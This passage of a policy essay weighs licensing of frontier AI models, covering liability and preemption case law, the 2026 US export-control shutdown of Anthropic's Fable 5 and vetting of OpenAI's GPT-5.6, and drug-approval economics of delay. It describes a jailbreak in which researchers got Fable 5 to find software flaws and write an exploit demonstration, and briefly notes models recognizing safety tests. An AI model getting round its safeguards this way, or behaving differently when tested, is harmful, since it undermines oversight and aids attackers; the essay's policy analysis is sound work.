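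The MAX is stronger evidence that a certificate can be wrong than that people relax because of one. Pilots could not have taken precautions against MCAS, because the crew manual did not describe it. Without the FAA, airlines would have had only Boeing's word that the plane was safe. The best evidence of false assurance concerns the manufacturer and the regulator. The special committee and the Department of Transportation OIG both found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, yet the process missed the danger. The Joint Authorities Technical Review urged the FAA to promote a culture that puts making a safe product ahead of complying with the rules. Calder's engineers could likewise miss a danger if they treated the authority's tests as a complete list.

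The authority could reduce this risk by making its licenses more specific. A license could name the version it covers, the tests that version passed and the dangers nobody tested for, and it could expire after a year. A hospital that read such a license would have less reason to cancel its own checks than one that saw only the word "approved".

### Approval as a defense in court

The prospect of paying damages gives Calder a reason to be careful even where the authority requires nothing. A license could weaken that incentive in two ways. Under a compliance defense, Calder argues that it took enough care because it followed the rules. A court may treat compliance as evidence of care, or a statute may make it a complete defense. Under preemption, federal law displaces the state law that an injured person is relying on, so the claim fails no matter how careless Calder was.

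The U.S. Supreme Court reached opposite results for medical devices and drugs on whether federal law preempts state lawsuits. *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery. His doctor had inflated it beyond its rated pressure, and the label advised against using it in arteries like his. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer, arguing that the catheter's design, labeling and manufacture were defective. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its strictest form of review for devices. A 1976 statute barred states from imposing device safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Eight of the nine justices held that the duties enforced in a lawsuit are requirements of this kind, so federal law barred the Riegels' claims.

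The protection depends on how closely the FDA has examined the device. Most new devices reach the market because the FDA finds them equivalent to older ones, and that finding does not block lawsuits. In 2005, the agency authorized 3,148 devices this way and gave premarket approval to only 32. It spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application for premarket approval. If Congress used the same wording for AI, a license based on a thorough review could protect Calder from lawsuits, while registration alone probably would not. Even full approval does not protect a company that broke the FDA's rules, because states may still award damages for violations.

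The majority defended trusting the regulator over a jury by noting that jurors see the person injured by a riskier design, but not the patients who benefited from it. In a case against Calder, jurors would similarly hear from the victims of a cyberattack, but not from the companies that had used the model to secure their software. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, quoted a former chief counsel of the FDA, who said that even the most thorough regulation may miss a product's dangers and that lawsuits add a separate layer of protection. Her argument is stronger for frontier models, given the limits of the tests that a license would rely on.

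The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a professional musician, lost her forearm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug entered an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of this danger but didn't specifically warn about the riskier of two intravenous methods. A Vermont jury found the warning inadequate and awarded $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced because of an earlier settlement. The Supreme Court let the verdict stand.

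The Court relied partly on the fact that Congress had passed a preemption clause for devices but never one for prescription drugs. The Court also relied on a rule that let Wyeth, the manufacturer, strengthen a warning immediately and seek the FDA's approval afterward. Wyeth therefore couldn't show that federal law had stopped it from warning doctors. There was evidence of at least 20 similar amputations since the 1960s, yet the trial court found that neither Wyeth nor the FDA had given more than passing attention to the choice between the two methods.

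An AI licensing law would therefore need to settle whether developers may add safeguards without prior approval, as well as whether it preempts lawsuits. If Calder had to wait for permission before adding a safeguard, it could argue that it was impossible to obey both the license and a state-law duty to make the model safer. Congress could prevent this by adopting the rule for drug warnings, which would let developers strengthen safeguards immediately and apply for approval later.

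### What weaker liability does to spending on safety

Suppose Calder 4 has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion in damages, which gives Calder an expected liability of $20 million. An $8 million safeguard that halves the risk would reduce that liability by $10 million, so Calder has a financial reason to add it. If approval allowed Calder to defeat 60% of claims by value, its expected liability would fall to $8 million. The safeguard would then reduce liability by only $4 million, which is less than it costs.

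| Share of claims defeated by approval | Expected liability without safeguard | Expected liability with safeguard | Saving | Does the $8 million safeguard pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | Yes |
| 20% | $16 million | $8 million | $8 million | Breaks even |
| 60% | $8 million | $4 million | $4 million | No |

The safeguard is worth buying in all three cases if Calder also counts the harm to other people, because it costs $8 million and prevents an expected $10 million of damage. The authority could make it a condition of the license, but officials will not think of every useful safeguard. Liability encourages Calder to look for the ones they have missed.

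A license could still leave the public safer overall, even if Calder skips the safeguard because approval protects it in court. Without a license, Calder would add the safeguard and cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%. The public is therefore safer with the license if the required tests and fixes cut the risk to 0.4%, but less safe if they cut it only to 0.7%.

Liability is also a weak incentive against the largest disasters. If Calder 4 caused $2 trillion in damage and Calder could pay only $50 billion before going bankrupt, the company would bear 2.5% of the loss even if it had no legal defense. Supporters of licensing can fairly say that fear of lawsuits would not prevent such a disaster anyway. Weaker liability matters more for serious harms that Calder could afford to pay for.

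Weaker liability could also make outside reviews less reliable when developers pay their own auditors, as they do under an Illinois law. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that ultimately only the uncertain threat of later lawsuits would discourage developers from hiring auditors who approve without real scrutiny. If approval blocked those lawsuits, it would remove that deterrent.

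### Clauses that deny immunity

Supporters of licensing can reply that this legal protection is not inevitable, because Congress can write a law that denies it. The June framework from Anthropic (2026) proposes that complying with federal rules should not in itself confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability". A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it has met specified requirements. The framework would also preserve state claims for damages and tell courts to favor state law when it is unclear whether federal law preempts it.

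The wording of such a clause matters. Under the 1976 device statute, complying with certain FDA orders, such as an order to repair or recall a device, did not relieve anyone of liability. Ginsburg cited this provision in her *Riegel* dissent, but the majority still barred the claims. The provision covered orders about defective devices, not approval, so a clause for AI should mention the license explicitly. Bullock also warns that courts often apply a preemption clause according to a state law's practical effect, so a clause that looks narrow can displace more state law than its drafters intended.

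A well-written clause would stop Calder from winning a case simply because it had a license, but Calder could still show the license to the jury. Levine's trial shows how this might work. The judge told jurors that they could consider Wyeth's compliance with FDA requirements but that it did not prove the warnings adequate. They still found Wyeth negligent. One verdict can't show how often approval sways a jury, but approval can matter even if it doesn't do so often. In the example, the safeguard is no longer worth its cost if the license persuades jurors to reject more than 20% of the claims that would otherwise have succeeded. Congress could forbid developers to mention the license at trial. But a complete ban on evidence about the license would also keep jurors from learning what Calder had told the authority, which an injured person might need to prove carelessness.

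The clause would affect insurers only indirectly, by making them pay claims that approval would otherwise have defeated. That gives them a reason to examine the model themselves. But frontier developers are few and have little history of large claims, so an insurer may find it cheaper to treat the license as proof of care. If the insurer charged Calder the same premium with or without the $8 million safeguard and covered the whole loss, Calder would save nothing by adding the safeguard. The authority could give insurers its full test results so that they could offer lower premiums for safeguards that work.

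## How the US government vetted models informally in 2026

No American law required a license to release an AI model in 2026. But the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to delay the wide release of one of its models. OpenAI's case is an example of informal vetting, a government review that is legally voluntary but developers feel unable to refuse.

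### From Mythos Preview to an executive order

The Information reported that in April Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview, which has powerful hacking abilities, only with selected partners. Anthropic chose that restriction itself, but by May officials were considering a compulsory one. Hassett compared his "proven safe" standard to the government's review of drugs. The White House then softened its position, and Castro quotes its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as saying the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

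Early drafts of an executive order gave the government 90 days of access to a model before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump planned to sign a broad version on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) linked the change to reported phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and from technology executives.

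Trump signed a weaker order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models were "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design "a voluntary framework" through which developers could give the government access to such a model "for a period of up to 30 days".

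The executive order sets the 30 days before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer would select together with the government, so the public might have to wait longer. News reports, such as PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), however, described the period as a month of review before public release.

The order also barred anyone from reading its section on frontier models as permission for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But it left agencies' powers under other laws intact and gave companies no rights they could enforce in court. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those other laws against Anthropic.

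### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the Fable launch several times and that officials had not objected.

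Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials it had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

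The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to obtain an export license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

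Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a license to export something. The Miami Herald reported that Commerce threatened criminal and civil penalties, and an export control expert told the paper that the department had never before used the statutory power it cited. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the extension of export controls to models and access to them unprecedented.

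The directive's legal basis was doubtful. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but someone who prompts Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce also cited a regulation on military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet applied its restriction to foreigners of every nationality. A legal technology company challenged the directive in court on June 23.

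### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix or withdraw the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports his account, in which officials imposed the controls reluctantly and hoped Fable 5 could return soon. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

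Several sources told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic this launch would be the first test of the new executive order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). According to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, one reason for restricting foreigners in particular was that China might copy the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers.

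The government had grounds for concern. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, and only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from similar abilities. Officials who heard of a hole in those safeguards could not immediately know how large it was. If it had been large, each day of delay would have given criminals more time to use it.

Anthropic's side disputed the accounts of both its conduct and the danger. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic never refused to fix the problem and had earlier revoked a telecom company's access to Mythos without any threat of export controls (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and warned that applying the same standard to every developer would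 "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask.

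If these findings are right, the jailbreak doesn't meet the test for added risk that Anderljung and colleagues proposed, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that result, though Moussouris's reading supports it. An official might have worried that one bypass meant there were others. The government hasn't published an assessment that would let outsiders decide between the two accounts.

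Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that he named CAISI as the place where Commerce assesses models. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter because no such review was required. Commerce could therefore impose the requirement more easily than Anthropic could satisfy it, because the State, Defense and Energy departments would have reviewed any application by Anthropic for an export license.

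### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, and the two sides met virtually every day. On June 26, Commerce let a list of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access on July 1. Customers had used Fable 5 for three days before losing access.

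It returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The service passes blocked requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work beside official testers, and computing power for government research.

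According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had led to the shutdown. But they may have reached that view only after the shutdown, and strong safeguards can still have a flaw that needs fixing.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The word "approve" suggests that he saw the outcome as an official approval, though Trump had signed an order four weeks earlier disclaiming any authority to require one.

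### GPT-5.6 and Astra

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. A source told Axios they asked because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month and expected to stagger the release, but it had not expected to need government approval for each customer.

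On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", but the public announcement said only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company agreed anyway because it saw cooperation as the surest route to a broad release within weeks.

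CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). The official said that testing was voluntary and that companies alone decided when to release their models.

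That was legally accurate, since nobody had ordered OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had just seen Commerce shut down a competitor's model. In his July testimony, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's path. After that warning, few companies would treat the reviews as optional.

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. An official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" information just because it was unclassified (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, while companies outside the meetings had to rely on leaks.

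According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework excludes open-weight models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, a company would have to store the model securely, log who used it and limit its employees' access. The framework therefore also restricts internal deployment, which a release license would not.

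This secrecy could strengthen incumbents. Smaller and open-source developers told Fortune that customers might prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Open-weight developers avoid the review but cannot offer buyers whatever reassurance it provides.

The administration later reviewed OpenAI's Astra before its release, through the voluntary process that Altman praised in September. Axios noted that much of the government's approach was still unclear to the public, even as leading companies took part.

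### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards, including independent audits and protections against models gaining unintended access to other systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also reported that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the four-point commitment. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the arrangement as self-regulation.

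In December, the administration's AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Auditors can examine a company continuously, unlike a 30-day review of one model. But the agreement is no more enforceable than the June framework, and the companies will hire their own auditors.

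### Whether this was licensing in disguise

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in July that the executive order's voluntary tests had produced "a licensing system in disguise". In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), he reasons that after the Fable shutdown, companies will expect retaliation if they refuse a test. If no company dares to refuse, the test works like a license. He calls the result worse than formal licensing because officials don't have to publish a standard, give reasons or hear an appeal.

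| | Formal approval, as Londoño describes it | Export controls on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Technical grounds tied to specific risks | None published |
| Reasons | Open to public and scientific criticism | A letter without specifics and verbal evidence |
| Way to contest the decision | Appeal | Private negotiation or a lawsuit |
| If officials do nothing | No release | Release goes ahead |

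Kessler's testimony and OpenAI's reluctant cooperation support the first part of the argument, but the Fable case fits it less well. Anthropic had let the government test the model before launch, and the shutdown followed a dispute over a flaw discovered afterward. Fable 5 went on sale without approval and officials then had to act to stop it, which is closer to a blocking power than a license. GPT-5.6 is the better example of disguised licensing, since OpenAI waited for officials to approve its customers.

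Whether informal vetting is worse depends on what a developer most needs. Londoño is right that Anthropic could not have known in advance what would get Fable 5 withdrawn, especially since the agencies had not yet set the order's threshold. But the delays of 13 and 18 days were much shorter than the 90 days Calder might wait for a license. Londoño's comparison also assumes a well-run formal regime, although he warns in the same article that such regimes invite regulatory capture and political favoritism. Congress could write a licensing law with secret tests and no useful appeal.

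The events of June show that developers are not always free to release what they like, even without a licensing law. Anyone who objects that a license would bring delay or arbitrary decisions therefore has to compare it with informal vetting, which brought both. But the episode can't show how officials would behave under a licensing statute, because none was in force. Nobody applied for approval under published criteria, and no authority had to defend a refusal.

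Two companies' experiences also cannot show why the government treated them differently. Anthropic was already in court challenging the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply chain risk" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), and some observers saw the shutdown as further punishment. A White House official denied any connection. OpenAI's model was not yet on sale, which helped the company because officials could ask for a limited launch instead of a recall.

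Londoño opposes FDA-style approval but concludes that Congress should create a statutory regime limited to significant risks, with checks on the regulators. Anthropic took a similar position on the night of the shutdown, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process "that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

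## What delay costs and what it prevents

Export controls kept Fable 5, a public model, offline for 18 days, and a licensing requirement could delay a release for months. Even someone who expects catastrophe can object to the delay, because useful models also save lives and money. Economists have tried since the 1970s to measure the losses from similar delays in medicine.

### Two errors and unequal blame

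A regulator can cause deaths by approving a product that turns out to be harmful or by holding back one that would have done good. Patients die from taking a dangerous heart drug if the FDA approves it, and they die from heart disease if the FDA delays a drug that would have treated it.

Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 article on drug regulation, observed that doctors can trace an injury to a particular drug, but the people a drug would have helped can rarely be identified. Politicians therefore pay more attention to the injuries. Alexander Schmidt, then the FDA's commissioner, said the agency could not find a single congressional hearing in its history into a failure to approve a drug. Hearings that criticized an approval had been so frequent over ten years that the agency had not tried to count them. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to delay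 approval.

A few cautious officials can hold up approvals. FDA staff told Seidman that one official who distrusted drug companies had been able to block heart drugs, and the agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. An AI authority with only three qualified biologists could have the same problem.

Regulators also face pressure to approve. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, told the Senate that drug companies pushed the FDA a thousand times harder than consumer groups did. If an authority delayed Calder 4, Calder and its investors would complain at once. But an official would surely face more blame for approving a model that then helped to start an epidemic than for spending an extra month on a harmless one.

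### What the drug studies found

The best-known estimate of the losses from caution comes from Sam Peltzman, Stigler's former student, who in 1973 studied the 1962 amendments that made manufacturers prove their drugs worked. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he built a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from the demand for medical care. He forecast that under the old law companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual figure was about 16, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

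By Seidman's account, Peltzman calculated that consumers saved about $100 million a year by buying fewer ineffective drugs. They lost $300 million to $400 million from having fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million from weaker competition. He was less sure about safety, but thought the amendments had so far prevented few disasters and delayed no extraordinary cures. He also thought Americans would probably be better off accepting more risk of another thalidomide in return for faster progress.

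Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that this method attributes the whole decline in new drugs to regulation. Companies might also have run out of easy discoveries, or adopted costlier safety tests as the science improved. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. Stanley Lebergott told a Senate subcommittee that this fear alone would have reduced the number of adventurous drugs, even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Peltzman's estimate is therefore probably too high, but the decline was real. The FDA had argued that only unimportant drugs were disappearing, yet Grabowski and colleagues found that new drugs' share of sales fell from 20% in 1957–61 to 5.5% in 1967–71, a slightly steeper fall than in the number of new drugs.

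The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain instead of relying on forecasts. He assumed that the two countries had regulated drugs more similarly before 1962. He looked at the drugs each introduced from 1962 to 1971 and surveyed doctors in both. British doctors considered the drugs unavailable in the United States important, but most American doctors had never heard of them. Wardell concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution. In 1974, the head of the FDA's drug bureau retracted the agency's earlier denials of a "drug lag". The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* gives examples of the lag, such as the tuberculosis drug rifampin, which 50 other countries approved first.

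Much of the wait was for the FDA itself. *FDA Drug Approval*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, put the average approval time at 20 months, including 17 months with the agency. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge manufacturers fees in return for meeting review deadlines. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found that approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002, and credited the fee laws with about two-thirds of the decline in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*.

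Faster reviews seem to have been worth the added risk. Philipson and Sun estimated that faster reviews brought benefits of $18 billion to $31 billion, and that the loss of safety cost at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The economist Mary Olson studied the safety of 310 drugs approved from 1990 to 2001 (summarized in AHRQ's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*). When a review was ten months shorter, doctors and patients reported 12% more serious adverse reactions in the drug's first two years, and 11% more deaths from them. Olson adjusted for how novel each drug was and how many people used it, but other differences between the drugs may have affected the results.

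Faster approval is most valuable when the harm is already happening. *Peltzman Revisited* found that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

### Approvals just before a deadline

A deadline can also make reviewers hurry. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs. After the FDA found mistakes in their data, Carpenter published corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later received the most severe type of warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others (KFF Health News, *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*). The original figures were 14% and 3%.

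*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found the same pattern over a longer period and suggested that reviewers rush the final stage, when they settle the label warnings and risk management plans. In reply, *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) argued that the study contained clear errors and ignored obvious confounding factors. For example, a drug with worrying trial results might keep reviewers busy until the last day and also cause problems later, even if no one rushed. After correcting for both the errors and the confounding factors, Schick and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship.

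The dispute remains unsettled. Nardinelli worked for the FDA and Carpenter was defending his earlier finding, so both sides had a stake in the answer. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that deadlines may do more good than harm even if they cause some mistakes. An AI authority could reduce deadline pressure by allowing itself one short extension if it states its reasons, but each extra day of delay would have a downside.

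### When a review is worth the wait

A review is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents exceeds the social benefit lost to the delay. If the review holds Calder 4 back for 60 days and society loses $50 million a day, the delay costs $3 billion. If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, the review must have at least a 0.3% chance of preventing one to justify that cost. An authority that reviewed 30 such models a year would have to prevent about one catastrophe every 11 years to break even.

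| Delay | Daily benefit lost | Harm from a catastrophe | Cost of delay | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | $50 million | $1 trillion | $3 billion | 0.3% |
| 14 days | $50 million | $1 trillion | $0.7 billion | 0.07% |
| 60 days | $500 million | $1 trillion | $30 billion | 3% |
| 60 days | $50 million | $10 trillion | $3 billion | 0.03% |

The probability in this calculation is the chance that a review prevents a catastrophe, which is lower than the chance that the model would cause one, because a review can fail. If reviewers noticed half of all catastrophic models and their response worked in 60% of those cases, a review would prevent 30% of catastrophes. The delay would then be worthwhile only if Calder 4 had at least a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe.

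Nobody can measure that chance well. Peltzman had the same difficulty with safety, because he could not know how many disasters like thalidomide the amendments would prevent. An FDA witness rejected his approach because "we do not know how to put a dollar value on a human life". But officials have to weigh benefits against costs even if they refuse to calculate them, and the agency went on to assert that the benefits of regulation far outweighed its costs, without measuring either.

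The calculation also leaves out the cost of testing, which Carpenter and Ezell consider the main cost of approval regulation. Many of the losses in Peltzman's study came from drugs that companies never developed. If the cost of testing led Calder to abandon a model, the public would lose all of the model's benefits rather than 60 days of them.

### What the public loses each day

Calder's revenue is a poor measure of the daily loss. It can be far too low, because a hospital might pay $1,000 for work that saves it $50,000, and people who use a free version pay nothing. It can also be too high, because customers who can't buy Calder 4 may buy a rival's model instead, in which case Calder loses a sale but the public may lose very little.

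The public can also keep using Calder 3 during the delay. If Calder 3 brings benefits worth $200 million a day and Calder 4 would bring $250 million, each day of delay costs $50 million, not $250 million.

Some people can lose more from a delay than the average. In his 1973 Senate testimony, Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs on sale in Britain but not in the United States. Senator Gaylord Nelson and the FDA suggested that Americans had a viable alternative, propranolol, but some patients with asthma or heart failure could not tolerate it. Similarly, a laboratory with a problem that only Calder 4 could solve would gain little from having Calder 3.

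New models now appear so often that a review could last almost as long as a model stays current. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 by November, about one new version every two and a half months. A 60-day review would take up most of that interval, and after a 90-day review, a model's successor might be ready before the model itself went on sale. Castro notes that the FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft, and even a tenth of that time would span several versions of a model.

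But the lag would not necessarily grow. If Calder keeps training new models during each review, the public stays 60 days behind. The lag grows only if the wait slows down the next model, perhaps because Calder needs the revenue or learns from its users' complaints. The authority could shorten the wait by testing during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes. That testing would not delay the release, since Calder could not have released the model yet.

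Delay also does less harm where something else is the bottleneck. Amodei writes that drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he expects AI to "jam or overload" the pipeline unless governments reform it. If he is right, receiving Calder 4's drug designs two months late would hardly change how many new drugs reach patients each year.

### Models that find software flaws

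The harm from delay is harder to estimate for a model that finds flaws in software, because it can help both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. If no other model has this ability, holding Calder 4 back leaves the balance between attackers and defenders roughly unchanged. But if criminals can already download a comparable foreign model, the review mainly holds back the defenders. Castro adds that many critical systems run on insecure code that attackers exploit without advanced AI, so defenders have plenty to do as soon as they get access.

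The authority could let banks, hospitals and software companies use Calder 4 during the 60-day review and fix the vulnerabilities they find before the public release, much as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. Small organizations without early access would not get this head start. Under the June executive order, by contrast, the government's 30 days came before the release to trusted partners, so defenders had to wait too.

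If the authority does shut defenders out, the cost of the delay should include their losses. An extra $100 million a day in damage from attacks that Calder 4 could have prevented would triple that cost to $9 billion and raise the break-even probability to 0.9%.

### Competition with China

In May 2025, Altman told senators that the American lead over China was "not a huge amount of time" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*). He said that staying ahead required regulation that "does not slow us down". Castro argues that American companies would bear the burden of pre-approval while foreign competitors faced fewer constraints. The argument depends heavily on the length of the lead, which neither Altman nor Castro measured. A 60-day delay would cut a six-month lead for American customers to about four months, but it would eliminate a two-month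 lead.

Some evidence suggests that a lead can disappear quickly. Chow reported that Chinese models nearly caught up with American ones within months in how often they recognize safety tests, though this is only one ability. Uncertainty could do more damage than the delay itself. Castro expects it to discourage investment and experimentation, which would slow the development of later models.

The interruptions of 2026 are weak evidence that delay does little to slow AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI each lost less than three weeks, and both had more advanced models within months. But nobody knows how fast they would have moved without the interruptions. Each company was also delayed only once, for much less time than a 60- or 90-day review, which would apply to every model.

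A release license may also harm the United States less than critics fear. Congress could apply it to Chinese companies that sell models to Americans, which would leave American developers at a disadvantage mainly abroad. The armed forces could use Calder 4 before its public release. If Chinese developers improve their models partly by training them on the answers of American models, delaying an American release would delay Chinese developers too.

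A delay of weeks would therefore erase the United States' lead only if the lead were just weeks long, or if the reviews slowed development as well as release. A lead that short is possible but unproven. Whether reviews would slow development depends on what developers are allowed to do with a model during the review.

### Use inside the company during the review

While the authority examined Calder 4, a release license would let Calder's employees keep using the model to write code, run experiments and help build Calder 5. This protects the American lead, but it leaves the public exposed to theft of the model and the other dangers that arise before release.

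Drug regulation once had a similar gap. The FDA kept thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s, but until 1962 the law let manufacturers distribute unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. Seidman recounts that about 20,000 American patients received thalidomide this way, including 624 reported as pregnant. Women who had taken these tablets early in pregnancy gave birth to ten babies with deformities. The 1962 amendments extended the FDA's control to the testing of drugs on people.

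If half of the danger from Calder 4 came from its use inside the company, a release license could address only the other half. The delay in the earlier example would then be worthwhile only if the model had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, instead of 1%.

The delay could also widen the gap between the models companies have and those the public can use. If Calder normally released a model 30 days after finishing it, a 60-day review would give its employees a lead of 90 days. With a new version every two and a half months, Calder would always have at least one finished model that the public could not use. If these models sped up Calder's research, as in Amodei's fourth risk, the gap in ability could grow even if the delay stayed the same. Outside researchers would find a model's flaws later, and everyone else would have less warning of what was coming. Some developers might avoid the review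 by keeping their best models in-house and selling only the models' output.

This gap already exists without licensing, since Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public though no law required it to. The objection also supports a broader law at least as well as no law. A legislature could require approval before internal deployment, or let Calder use the model during the review for anything except building its successor. The administration already asks companies, under its voluntary framework, to limit employees' access during the 30-day review.

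Rules on how developers use their unreleased models would reduce the danger inside the company, but they would also slow American research, which a release license mostly would not. A legislator who answers the argument about China by saying that developers can keep working with their unreleased models has to accept the risks of that work. If the law restricts internal use instead, the length of the American lead matters much more.

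## How a license could give governments control over what models say

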